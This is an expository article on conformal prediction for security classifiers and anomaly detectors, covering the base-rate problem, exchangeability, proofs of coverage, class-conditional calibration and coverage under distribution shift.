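# Conformal prediction in machine learning security: error guarantees for detecting attacks and anomalies

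## Error rates in security classifiers and what conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error rate to the output of a trained model. It compares the model's score for a new input with its scores for examples not used in training, then returns either a set of possible labels or an alarm. The user sets the maximum error rate beforehand, and this bound holds for any model and a finite number of examples, as long as the order of past and new examples carries no information. This condition is hard to meet in security, because attackers choose their inputs and because software and network traffic keep changing.

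When a malware classifier gives a file a score of 0.87, training does not guarantee that 87 of every 100 files with that score are malware. Even if a vendor had confirmed that rate on a test collection that was half malware, the rate would be far lower on an office network, where malware is rare. So an analyst cannot tell from the score how often such files are harmless, which she needs to know to decide whether to quarantine the file.

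A detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a clean input or miss an attack. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and detection power is the share of attacks or anomalies that it flags (security papers often call this the "detection rate" or "true positive rate"). Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold, so a higher threshold lowers both rates and a lower one raises both. A detector that flags every input has perfect detection power but is useless, because it also flags every clean input.

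### The base rate

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean events. If it also catches every attack, it raises 10,099 alarms a day, of which 100, about 1%, are real attacks. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates and for a detector that catches 70 of the 100 attacks.

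| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right, if the detector catches all 100 attacks | Alarms that are right, if it catches 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% | 88% |

The values vary much more down a column than across a row. Clean events outnumber attacks by roughly ten thousand to one, so whether the alarms are worth investigating depends on the false-alarm rate.

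People tend to overlook how rare attacks are when they interpret alarms, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduced it to the field with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considered a small computer site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, only two thirds of the alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time missed his target by at least a factor of ten. The calculation does not depend on those systems, which are now obsolete.

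When Axelsson wrote, nobody had measured how many false alarms people would tolerate in a security setting. He drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and assumed that at most half of the alarms could be false. Those studies suggested that even this limit was generous, because most operators have stopped believing the device by that point. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a journal article on how to respond to alarms, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

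### What the method does with a score

Suppose a company sets aside a calibration set of 999 clean files that its classifier never saw in training. It gives each file a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the more unusual an example looks to a model. A malware detector's malware score can serve as the nonconformity score. When a new file arrives, the company scores it too and ranks it among the 1,000 files.

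The guarantee requires the thousand files to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new file is clean and exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to have any of the thousand ranks. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the new file ranks among the ten highest therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaged over the calibration sets that the company might have collected. This holds however accurate the classifier is. The rank, counted from the highest score and divided by 1,000, is the conformal p-value, and a small p-value means an unusual input. If the new file scores 0.87 and only four of the 999 clean files score at least that high, it ranks fifth and its p-value is 0.005. The analyst then knows that about one clean file in 200 would look this suspicious.

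The same ranking can produce a set of labels, called a prediction set, instead of an alarm. The user checks how unusual the input would look if each label were the true one, and keeps every label that the ranking does not rule out at the chosen error level. For a malware classifier, the set can contain "malware" alone, "clean" alone, both, or neither. At an error level of 10%, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average, which is the coverage theorem in its simplest form. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that this holds even when the model fits the data very badly. A bad model produces large sets, which meet the guarantee but are of little use. They therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, although any score gives the guarantee.

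The alarm version bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed attacks. A classifier that assigned scores at random would still keep false alarms to 1%, but it would catch only 1% of attacks. Bounding missed attacks in the same way would require a calibration set of attacks exchangeable with future ones, and attackers have no reason to keep new attacks exchangeable with old ones.

The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the rule can be. With 999 clean files, the most extreme rank is one in a thousand, so the company needs at least 9,999 to use the 0.01% row of the table. A bound on the false-alarm rate also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Bounding the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of clean inputs among the flagged ones, requires separate proofs.

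### Where security data break the assumption

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report by the US standards institute NIST. The report sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker controls and knows.

Evasion means altering an input at test time so that a model gets it wrong. A malware author might pad a malicious file with harmless code until its score drops. Researchers have demonstrated evasion against classifiers for malware, PDF files and Android apps, and against network intrusion detectors. An altered file is no longer exchangeable with the calibration files, so the coverage theorem does not apply to it. The false-alarm rate on unaltered files does not change, but the detector misses more attacks.

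Poisoning is tampering with the data used to train or calibrate a model. Poisoned training data can ruin the classifier, but the ranking against a clean calibration set remains valid because it doesn't depend on the classifier being good. Poisoning the calibration set is worse for conformal prediction. If an attacker gets high-scoring files into it under the label "clean", new malware no longer stands out in the ranking. Axelsson listed a related weakness of anomaly detectors in 2000, that an intruder might gradually train the system to treat his activity as normal. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted security applications, including programs that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and spam filters (2008).

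Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to their labels, that makes a trained model outdated. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a new version of a phone's operating system changes what ordinary apps do, or one family of malware replaces another. Conformal prediction then ranks October's files against a January calibration set that no longer resembles them. Drift can also break the bound on false alarms, because the clean files have changed along with the malicious ones.

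All of these problems can affect anomaly detection. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user, a machine or a network and flags whatever departs from it. The alternative, signature detection, looks for patterns of known attacks and has trouble with new ones. Conformal prediction suits anomaly detection well because the calibration set needs only normal examples, and a security team has plenty of those. However, Vassilev and colleagues single out the need for very low rates of both kinds of error as a specific difficulty of machine learning in this area.

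### Origins

Researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed conformal prediction in the 1990s and first applied it outside security. Gammerman (2025), in *Machine learning*, reprints the inaugural lecture he gave there in 1996. In it he complained that the classifiers of the day put each point on one side of a boundary or the other, without indicating that cases near the boundary were doubtful.

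The first full paper, *Learning by Transduction* by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, appeared at a conference in 1998 and was republished online in 2013. It dealt with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The training examples that fix the boundary's position, usually few, are called support vectors. A theorem bounded the classifier's probability of error, but using the bound required knowing the distribution of the data, which is unknown in practice.

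They got around this by training twice. They added the new example to the training set with the first label and counted the support vectors, then did the same with the second label. The new example must be a support vector in at least one of the two runs. If only 5% of the examples in a run are support vectors, a new example with its correct label has at most about a 5% chance of being one of them. Becoming a support vector under a label is therefore evidence against that label, and the evidence is stronger when there are fewer support vectors. The confidence in the other label is one minus the fraction of examples that are support vectors in the run with the rejected label.

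Gammerman and colleagues tried the procedure on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 digits for training and 100 for testing. It made five errors and left one digit undecided, while the ordinary support vector machine made one error. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached their confidence figures to those. They also reported a second number, the "possibility" of the data, which is low when neither label fits. Predictions on such data were typically very poor. This second number may be more interesting for security, because an analyst should look at a file that resembles neither known malware nor known clean software.

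Retraining the model for every new input and every candidate label is practical for a hundred digits, but not for a scanner that sees millions of files. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Papadopoulos and colleagues with solving this problem in 2002 by training once on one part of the data and calibrating on another. This method is split conformal prediction, the version used in the example of the 999 files, and it is also called "inductive" conformal prediction. Gammerman and Vovk (2007), in *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, explain that induction first forms a general rule and then applies it, while transduction goes straight from past examples to the new one. Mathematical results about an inductive rule usually involve two numbers, the accuracy wanted and the probability of achieving it, while results about transduction involve only a probability of error.

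Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer collected the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, which had a second edition in 2022. Parts of the idea are much older. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work from the 1940s on tolerance regions and rank tests.

### Proofs, controlled attacks and replays

The evidence on conformal prediction in security comes in three forms, each suited to different questions. A proof shows that an error rate stays below its bound for every model and distribution that satisfy the assumptions, but it cannot show that a particular company's network satisfies them. Proofs of any kind are scarce in this area. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs cryptographers expect, and that most defences are used because they appear to work.

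In a controlled attack, researchers build an attack, run it against a defence and count the failures. One success shows that the defence can fail, but if no attack succeeds, researchers know only that the defence held against the attacks they tried. The result depends heavily on how much the attackers knew. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a far more serious test than one written for an undefended model.

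A replay feeds recorded data to a detector in its original order. It can show how the detector would have performed under changes that really happened, but the people in the recording were not reacting to that detector, and the result depends on the quality of the recording. Axelsson raised the second problem about the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors of the 1990s, which used simulated traffic modelled on a US Air Force base. When the testers introduced attacks that were new to the detectors, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false alarms stayed low because the testers had varied the attacks between training and test but not the background traffic. He could not check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

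## How the error guarantee is proved for a finite sample

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which the example of the 999 files used informally, and on an argument about ranks.

### Exchangeability

Examples Z₁, …, Zₘ, numbered in order of arrival, are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. This means that if we know which m values occurred but not their order, every order is equally likely.

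Exchangeable examples need not be independent. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 clean files, ten of them large, and an engineer draws files at random without putting any back. The draws are dependent, because drawing a large file first lowers the chance that the second is large from 10/1,000 to 9/999. But "large, then small" has probability (10/1,000) × (990/999), which equals the probability of "small, then large", (990/1,000) × (10/999). Reordering a longer sequence also leaves its probability unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable.

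A time trend breaks exchangeability. If files tend to grow from month to month, their sizes are more likely to appear in increasing order than in decreasing order, and the newest file tends to be the largest. A score that rises with file size would then make ordinary new files look unusual.

### The procedure

Let α be the error level that the user accepts, for example 0.1 for 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction then has four steps.

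1. Train a model on one part of the data and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y looks wrong for input x.
2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the n calibration examples, each with its true label.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
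4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The calibration examples must have no influence on step 1. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so scores computed on training examples would be too low, which would make the threshold too low. The same problem arises if a team trains two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The coverage guarantee then no longer holds, as Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain in an exercise.

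For example, a malware classifier gives each file a probability of being malware, and the score of a label is one minus the probability the classifier gives to that label. Nine calibration files, scored with their true labels, get 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. With α = 0.2, k is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.55.

If a new file has a malware probability of 0.97, the label "malware" scores 0.03 and stays in the set, while "clean" scores 0.97 and is excluded. If the probability is 0.52, "malware" scores 0.48 and "clean" scores 0.52. Both scores are below 0.55, so the set contains both labels and the analyst learns that the classifier cannot separate them at this error level. The table shows the results for both files at other error levels.

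| α | k | Threshold | Set for the file at 0.97 | Set for the file at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.31 | malware | empty |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.55 | malware | malware, clean |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.80 | malware | malware, clean |
| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | malware, clean | malware, clean |

In the last row, nine calibration files are too few for a 5% error level, so k exceeds the number of files and every file gets every label. A finite threshold requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 0.01 this means at least 99 calibration examples, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them.

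### The proof by ranks

Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new input with its true label. We cannot compute this score without knowing the label, but the proof only requires that it exists. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

Once training is over, the score is a fixed function, so applying it to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁. Assume for now that no two of them are equal. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the n+1 scores, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1).

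The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If Sₙ₊₁ is below q, at most k−1 calibration scores are below Sₙ₊₁, so its rank among all n+1 scores is at most k. If Sₙ₊₁ is above q, at least k calibration scores are below it and its rank is at least k+1. So the set contains the true label exactly when the new score has one of the k lowest ranks, and

coverage = k/(n+1).

Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, k/(n+1) is at least 1−α. Rounding up adds less than 1, so coverage is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). In the example with nine files, coverage is 8/10, exactly the 80% the user asked for.

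The n+1 in the formula for k accounts for the new example, whose score is not among the calibration scores. Suppose there are ten calibration scores and α = 0.2. A threshold at the eighth smallest score covers 80% of the calibration examples, but it covers a new example with probability only 8/11, about 73%. The formula gives k = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, which raises that probability to 9/11, about 82%.

Ties between scores can only raise coverage. If ties are broken at random, the n+1 ranks are again equally likely, so the new score has one of the k lowest ranks with probability k/(n+1), and is then no higher than q. Step 4 also keeps the label when the new score equals q but the random tie-break ranks it above k. The lower bound therefore holds with or without ties, but the upper bound can fail. If a classifier gives every file a probability of 0.5, all scores are equal, so every set contains both labels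 and coverage is 100% whatever α is. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the probability of a tie involving the new score to the upper bound.

### Where the quality of the model matters

In the proof, the model is only a fixed function that turns examples into numbers, so its quality affects the size of the prediction sets but not the error guarantee.

The coverage guarantee holds even if a classifier picks each file's malware probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With a large calibration set and α = 0.2, the threshold is close to 0.8, so a label stays in the set if its probability is at least about 0.2. About 60% of files get both labels. The other 40% get a single label, which is wrong half the time. The set therefore contains the correct label for about 60% + 20% = 80% of files, which matches the guaranteed coverage of 1 − α.

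If a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9 or more on about 80% of files, its threshold is about 0.1. No file gets both labels, and some get none because neither label reaches 0.9. The user can choose a much lower α before any file gets both labels.

### The conformal p-value

Written as a formula, the conformal p-value of a single input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n+1).

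The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, p could be zero, and a rule that flags inputs with p ≤ t would raise more false alarms than it should. The conformal p-value is a type of permutation-test p-value. Permutation tests date from the 1930s and compare the data with reordered copies of the same data. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, researchers who sampled the reorderings at random often left out the 1 until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can push the error rate far above its nominal level.

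For an alarm, the calibration set contains only clean examples and the score does not depend on a label. The guarantee is that a clean input gets a p-value of at most t with probability at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. Without ties, the p-value of a clean input is equally likely to be 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), and so on up to 1. Of these n+1 values, ⌊t(n+1)⌋ are at most t, so the probability that p ≤ t is ⌊t(n+1)⌋/(n+1), which is at most t. Ties can only make p larger and an alarm less likely, because the formula counts every tied calibration score as at least as high as the new one.

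Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) use this result in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* to turn the output of any one-class classifier into a test. A one-class classifier learns from normal examples only. In their notation, a low score indicates an unusual example, so their formula counts the calibration scores at or below the new score but is otherwise the same.

Prediction sets and p-values contain the same information. The prediction set consists of every candidate label whose p-value, computed from that label's score for the new input, is above α. For the file at 0.52 in the example, two calibration scores (0.55 and 0.80) are at least as high as the score of either label. Both p-values are therefore (1+2)/10 = 0.3, which is above 0.2, so both labels are in the set. For the file at 0.97, "malware" has a p-value of 1 because all nine calibration scores exceed 0.03. No calibration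 score reaches 0.97, so "clean" has a p-value of 1/10 = 0.1 and is excluded.

A label's p-value is at most α exactly when its score is above the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are below the label's score and at most n−k are at or above it, so the p-value is at most (n+1−k)/(n+1), which is no more than α. If the score is at or below the threshold, at most k−1 calibration scores are below the label's score and at least n−k+1 are at or above it, so the p-value is at least (n+2−k)/(n+1). This is more than α because rounding up to get k adds less than 1.

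### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction trains one model, but it cannot use the same example for both training and calibration. A team with 2,000 labelled files might train on 1,000 and calibrate on the other 1,000. The smaller training set may give a worse model and larger prediction sets.

Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration. For each candidate label y, it adds the new input to the data as if y were its label, trains a model on all n+1 examples, and uses it to score them all. It keeps y unless the new example's score ranks among the most unusual, under the same rule as before. The 1998 procedure with support vector machines worked this way.

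Scoring examples with a model that has trained on them does no harm here, because the model has trained on the new example too and overfits it as much as the others. When y is the true label, all n+1 examples were used in the same way in training, so their scores are exchangeable and the proof by ranks applies. The models trained with wrong labels do not affect coverage. The training algorithm must ignore the order of its examples. An algorithm that gave later examples more weight would treat the new one differently, and the guarantee could fail.

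Full conformal prediction requires the retraining that split conformal prediction avoids. It trains a model for each possible label of each new file, so with two labels and a million new files a day, it trains two million models a day. When predicting a number rather than a class, there are infinitely many candidate values, and the method is only practical with mathematical shortcuts or approximations.

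### Cross-conformal prediction

Cross-conformal prediction, a compromise based on cross-validation, divides the n examples into K folds and trains K models, each on all folds but one. Each example gets a score from the model that did not train on it. To test a label for a new input, the method compares the input's score with each example's score, using the model that left out that example's fold for both. It counts the comparisons in which the new input has the strictly higher score and keeps the label if the count is below (1−α)(n+1). With five folds, the method trains five models once and runs all five on each new input.

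The proven coverage is lower than for the other two versions, roughly 1−2α instead of 1−α. For 1,000 examples in five folds and α = 0.1, the bound from Angelopoulos and colleagues is about 79%. If every example is its own fold, the bound is exactly 1−2α, provided the order of the training examples doesn't affect the trained model. They also say that coverage generally reaches 1−α in practice.

The factor of 2 appears because the comparisons come from different models. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain it as a tournament in which an example beats another if its score is higher. When one model does all the scoring, the results follow a single ranking, so at most four of ten players can beat six or more others. With different models, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. They construct a tournament of ten in which seven players each win six games. In general, such cycles can nearly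 double the number of players with many wins, so the bound on the error rate doubles.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, apply the idea to anomaly detection, mainly because a small calibration set limits how low a p-value can go. If a team holds back 100 of its 200 normal examples for calibration, no p-value can be lower than 1/101, while calibrating on all 200 lowers the minimum to 1/201.

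Each detector has two variants. The one that needs less storage and time trains a final model on all the data and scores new inputs with it, while the calibration scores come from models that were each trained with part of the data left out. The other variant keeps all those models and scores the new input with each, so that the two scores in every comparison come from the same model. With one model per example, this takes a lot of storage, and a lot of time for every new input.

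Hennhöfer and Preisach call the p-values from both variants heuristic, because reusing the data breaks the rank argument, and they judge them by experiment. However, the variant that keeps its models has a weak finite-sample guarantee when each fold contains one example. Its p-value is then the leave-one-out cross-conformal p-value, and the tournament proof still applies because it does not need labels. So if the training algorithm ignores the order of its training examples, a clean input gets a p-value of at most t with probability at most 2t.

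No such bound covers the variant that needs less computation. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the corresponding procedure for predicting a number fails. Their algorithm always predicts 0 if it trains on an even number of examples and 1 if it trains on an odd number, and the true value is always 0. If the total number of examples and the fold size are both odd, every cross-validation error is zero, but the final model always predicts 1, so coverage is zero. Nobody would use this algorithm, but it shows that the variant needs the extra assumption that leaving out a few examples hardly changes the model.

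### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The coverage theorem describes the average coverage over calibration sets. A company has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives on future files may be above or below 1−α. For split conformal prediction with independent draws from one distribution, the size of this variation is known exactly.

Let F(v) be the probability that a new example, with its true label, scores v or less. Given the calibration set, the threshold q is fixed and the coverage on future examples is F(q). If the scores have a continuous distribution, and so no ties, applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage F(q) is the k-th smallest of these, so it follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, whatever the model or the data. Its mean is k/(n+1), the same coverage as in the proof by ranks. If (n+1)(1−α) is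 a whole number, its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2).

For α = 0.1 and n = 99 calibration examples, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 0.030, and about 95% of calibration sets give a coverage between 84% and 96%. With n = 999, the standard deviation is about 0.0095 and the range narrows to 88% to 92%. Halving the spread takes about four times as many calibration examples. In both cases, a little under half of all calibration sets give coverage below the nominal 90%.

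The variation matters more for alarms, because their error levels are lower. The company with 999 clean calibration files flags any file with a p-value of at most 0.01. Its false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the mean. On a network with a million clean events a day, the average is 10,000 false alarms a day, but about 95% of calibration sets give between 4,800 and 17,000. The company cannot tell from the calibration scores where in that range it is. Bates and colleagues also criticize the average guarantee because a company with one expensive data set can learn little from it about how its own detector will perform.

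The Beta distribution also shows how far to raise the threshold so that coverage falls below 1−α for only a small share of calibration sets. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, taking the 912th smallest score instead of the 900th gives at least 90% coverage for at least nine calibration sets in ten. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds with a stated probability for the calibration set the user actually has. The higher threshold makes prediction sets somewhat larger or, when the method is used to raise alarms, lowers detection power.

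Exchangeability alone does not ensure that coverage is close to 90% for a particular calibration set. Suppose an archive contains exactly 1,000 files and the engineer draws 999 of them for calibration. The draw determines which file remains, so coverage given that draw is either 0% or 100%. Averaged over all possible draws, coverage is still 90%, as the theorem requires.

Full conformal prediction lacks such a guarantee even with independent data. For any distribution in which no single input has positive probability, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that gives zero coverage on future examples for about a fraction α of data sets. The score is highly contrived, and they expect scores used in practice to behave much better. But for split conformal prediction with independent data, the Beta distribution bounds the probability of low coverage for any score.

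## What the proof does not promise

The 90% in the coverage theorem is an average over inputs as well as over calibration sets. Suppose 5% of the files a company receives are malicious. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 94.7% of the clean files and for none of the malicious ones, overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7%, or about 90%, and the theorem holds.

A classifier that has not learned to recognise malware can still reach 90% coverage. Suppose 5% of the calibration files are malicious, and the classifier gives every file, clean or malicious, a malware probability below 0.5. If a label's score is one minus its probability, the true label scores below 0.5 for every clean file and above 0.5 for every malicious one. The malicious files therefore have the highest 5% of the calibration scores. The threshold for 90% coverage falls below 0.5, and the label "malware" always scores above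 0.5, so it never enters a prediction set.

### Calibrating each class separately

The company can avoid this by giving each label its own threshold. To test the label "malware", it compares the new file only with the malicious files in the calibration set, and to test "clean" it uses only the clean ones. The formula for the p-value stays the same, except that n is now the number of calibration examples with the label under test. If the new file is malicious and exchangeable with the calibration files, it is also exchangeable with the malicious files among them, so the proof by ranks works within that class. Coverage is then at least 1−α for clean and malicious files separately.

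This is class-conditional calibration, a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction. In the Mondrian method, the user groups examples by their features, their labels or both, and calibrates within each group. A company could also group files by operating system. It has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration data.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tried the method on a public collection of 4,601 messages, using boosted decision trees as the classifier and 999 messages for calibration. At an error level of 5%, a single threshold gave average error rates of 3.64% on ordinary email and 9.06% on spam over eight random splits of the data. Calibrating the two classes separately changed these rates to 5.10% and 5.15%, and raised the share of messages that received both labels from 0.41% to 1.15%. Spam filters have changed since then, but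 the theorem behind the correction applies to any classifier. The single threshold also produced more errors on messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than on messages with many (2.86%). Vovk could have removed this difference by grouping messages by that feature.

The minimum calibration set size now applies to each class, so α = 0.01 requires at least 99 examples of each. If 5% of files are malicious, a random sample must contain about 1,980 files to include 99 malicious ones. On the network with 100 attacks in a million events, collecting 99 attacks would take about 990,000 events. Vovk suggests keeping groups above roughly 100 examples.

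The company can draw the two classes from different sources. Each class has its own threshold, so the proportions in the calibration set need not match those on the network. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that class-conditional coverage still holds when labels become more or less common, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The company can therefore use a calibration set that is half malware, provided that malware is exchangeable with future malware.

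If a classifier is poor, separate thresholds only enlarge its prediction sets. For example, if its malware probabilities have the same distribution for clean and malicious files, separate thresholds put the label "malware" in the sets of 90% of malicious files, as required, but also in the sets of 90% of clean files.

### Coverage for a single input

Coverage within a group is still an average, and an attacker can look for inputs within the group that have the lowest coverage. An analyst would prefer a guarantee for each input, so that the set contains the true label for at least 90% of files with exactly those features. No method can guarantee this for every distribution and still return informative sets.

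Vovk proves this by adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1−α at every input, whatever the data distribution. Then for any distribution in which no single input has positive probability, each possible label is in the prediction set with probability at least 1−α at almost every input. With two labels and α = 0.1, the wrong label has at least a 90% chance of being in the set.

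Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by changing the distribution slightly. For any input x and label y, the new distribution gives exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from the original. Now x has positive probability and its label is always y, so the method must include y at x with probability at least 1−α. But a data set of n examples shows the change only if (x, y) turns up in it, which happens with probability at most nε. Under the original distribution, the method must therefore include y at x with probability at least 1−α−nε. Since ε can be as small as we like and y can be any label, the method must include each label at x with probability at least 1−α.

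A method that ignores the data and returns all labels with probability 1−α, and the empty set otherwise, does just as well. This result applies to every distribution without repeated inputs, so a method that must work for all possible distributions cannot return small sets even when the actual distribution is simple.

Inputs that recur are an exception, because the method can calibrate on earlier copies. This helps with common software but not against an attacker who changes the file each time.

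*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts similar results that limit what one can infer about the average label at a given input. If the label is 1 for malware and 0 for clean, this average is the probability that a file with those features is malware, which is the number an analyst would most want.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for weaker guarantees that might still be possible. One candidate is coverage of 1−α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, without the groups being named beforehand. A crude way to get this is to run the ordinary method at error level αδ. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, the method is run at 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, they affect at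 most 0.5/5, or 10%, of it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better at predicting a number when no input recurs. In the example, the intervals' average length must be at least 90% of the shortest average length that gives 99.5% coverage, even for someone who knows the distribution.

Guarantees are still possible for groups chosen in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes, among later work, a more flexible version that requires the coverage errors to average to zero when weighted by a chosen function of the input. A function that is 1 for files from servers and 0 for all others gives the guarantee for files from servers. Another approach draws a random point near the new input and gives more weight to calibration examples close to that point. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage is then at least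 1−α for each position of the random point, averaged over the new inputs that could have led to it. This amounts to a guarantee for a neighbourhood of inputs whose width the user chooses.

### How much coverage a change in the data can cost

All these guarantees still assume that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration data. When it doesn't, the loss of coverage depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

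d(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Total variation distance is the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If 5% of October's files are of a type that did not exist in January, and the rest follow the January distribution, the distance is 0.05.

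The prediction set containing the true label is also an event, so a distance of 0.05 lowers coverage by at most five percentage points, for example from 90% to 85%. The same distance matters much more for an alarm with a low error level. If 5% of clean files are new and the detector flags all of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% rises to about 5.1%. On a network that handles a million clean files a day, that means about 51,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

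Data usually change gradually, so that old calibration examples differ more from the new input than recent ones do. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, allow for this by giving each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ. The weights, including one for the new input, add up to 1, and no calibration example may weigh more than the new input. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration scores up to and including it have a total weight of at least 1−α. Then

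coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where Z is the whole sequence of examples, ending with the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the i-th and the new example swapped. With exchangeable data, a swap leaves the distribution unchanged, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns. Equal weights give the standard method.

Suppose a company has 100 calibration files from each of the last twelve months, and the swap distance grows by 0.02 for every month of a file's age. With equal weights, the average distance is about 0.13, so guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 77%. If the company halves the weight with each month of age, the average distance is about 0.04 and guaranteed coverage is 86%. But the threshold then varies more, about as much as if it were computed from 300 equally weighted files instead of 1,200.

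The company would not know these distances in practice. Estimating total variation distance is impractical without the probability densities, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). The bound is therefore more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a coverage figure.

This bound can also be far too pessimistic. If January's scores were all even thousandths and October's were all odd thousandths, evenly spread between 0 and 1, no score would occur in both months. The total variation distance would be 1, yet coverage would hardly change. The original version of the bound already improves on the one above by comparing scores instead of raw data, so changes in the files that don't affect the scores do not loosen it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which only compares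 the probabilities of scoring below each possible threshold. In the example, this distance is about 0.002.

### Reweighting for a known change

The company can restore the full guarantee under covariate shift if it knows how its inputs have changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. To restore the guarantee, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by the ratio w(x) of the new probability density at its input to the old one.

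Say 80% of the calibration files come from laptops and 20% from servers, but the proportions are reversed on the new network. The true labels of laptop files all score below 0.2, and those of server files are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a large calibration set, the unweighted threshold for 90% coverage is 0.5, because all the laptop files and half the server files score below it. On the new network, the same threshold covers only 20% + 40% = 60% of files. Weighting laptop files by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and server files by 0.8/0.2 = 4 raises the threshold to 0.875, which covers 20% + 70% = 90% of the new network's files.

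The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Given the n+1 examples but not their order, the probability that a particular example is the new one is proportional to its weight, instead of being the same for every example. A weighted threshold therefore has the right coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues call such data "weighted exchangeable". Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same argument works for any change in distribution if the ratio of new to old probabilities is known for inputs and labels together.

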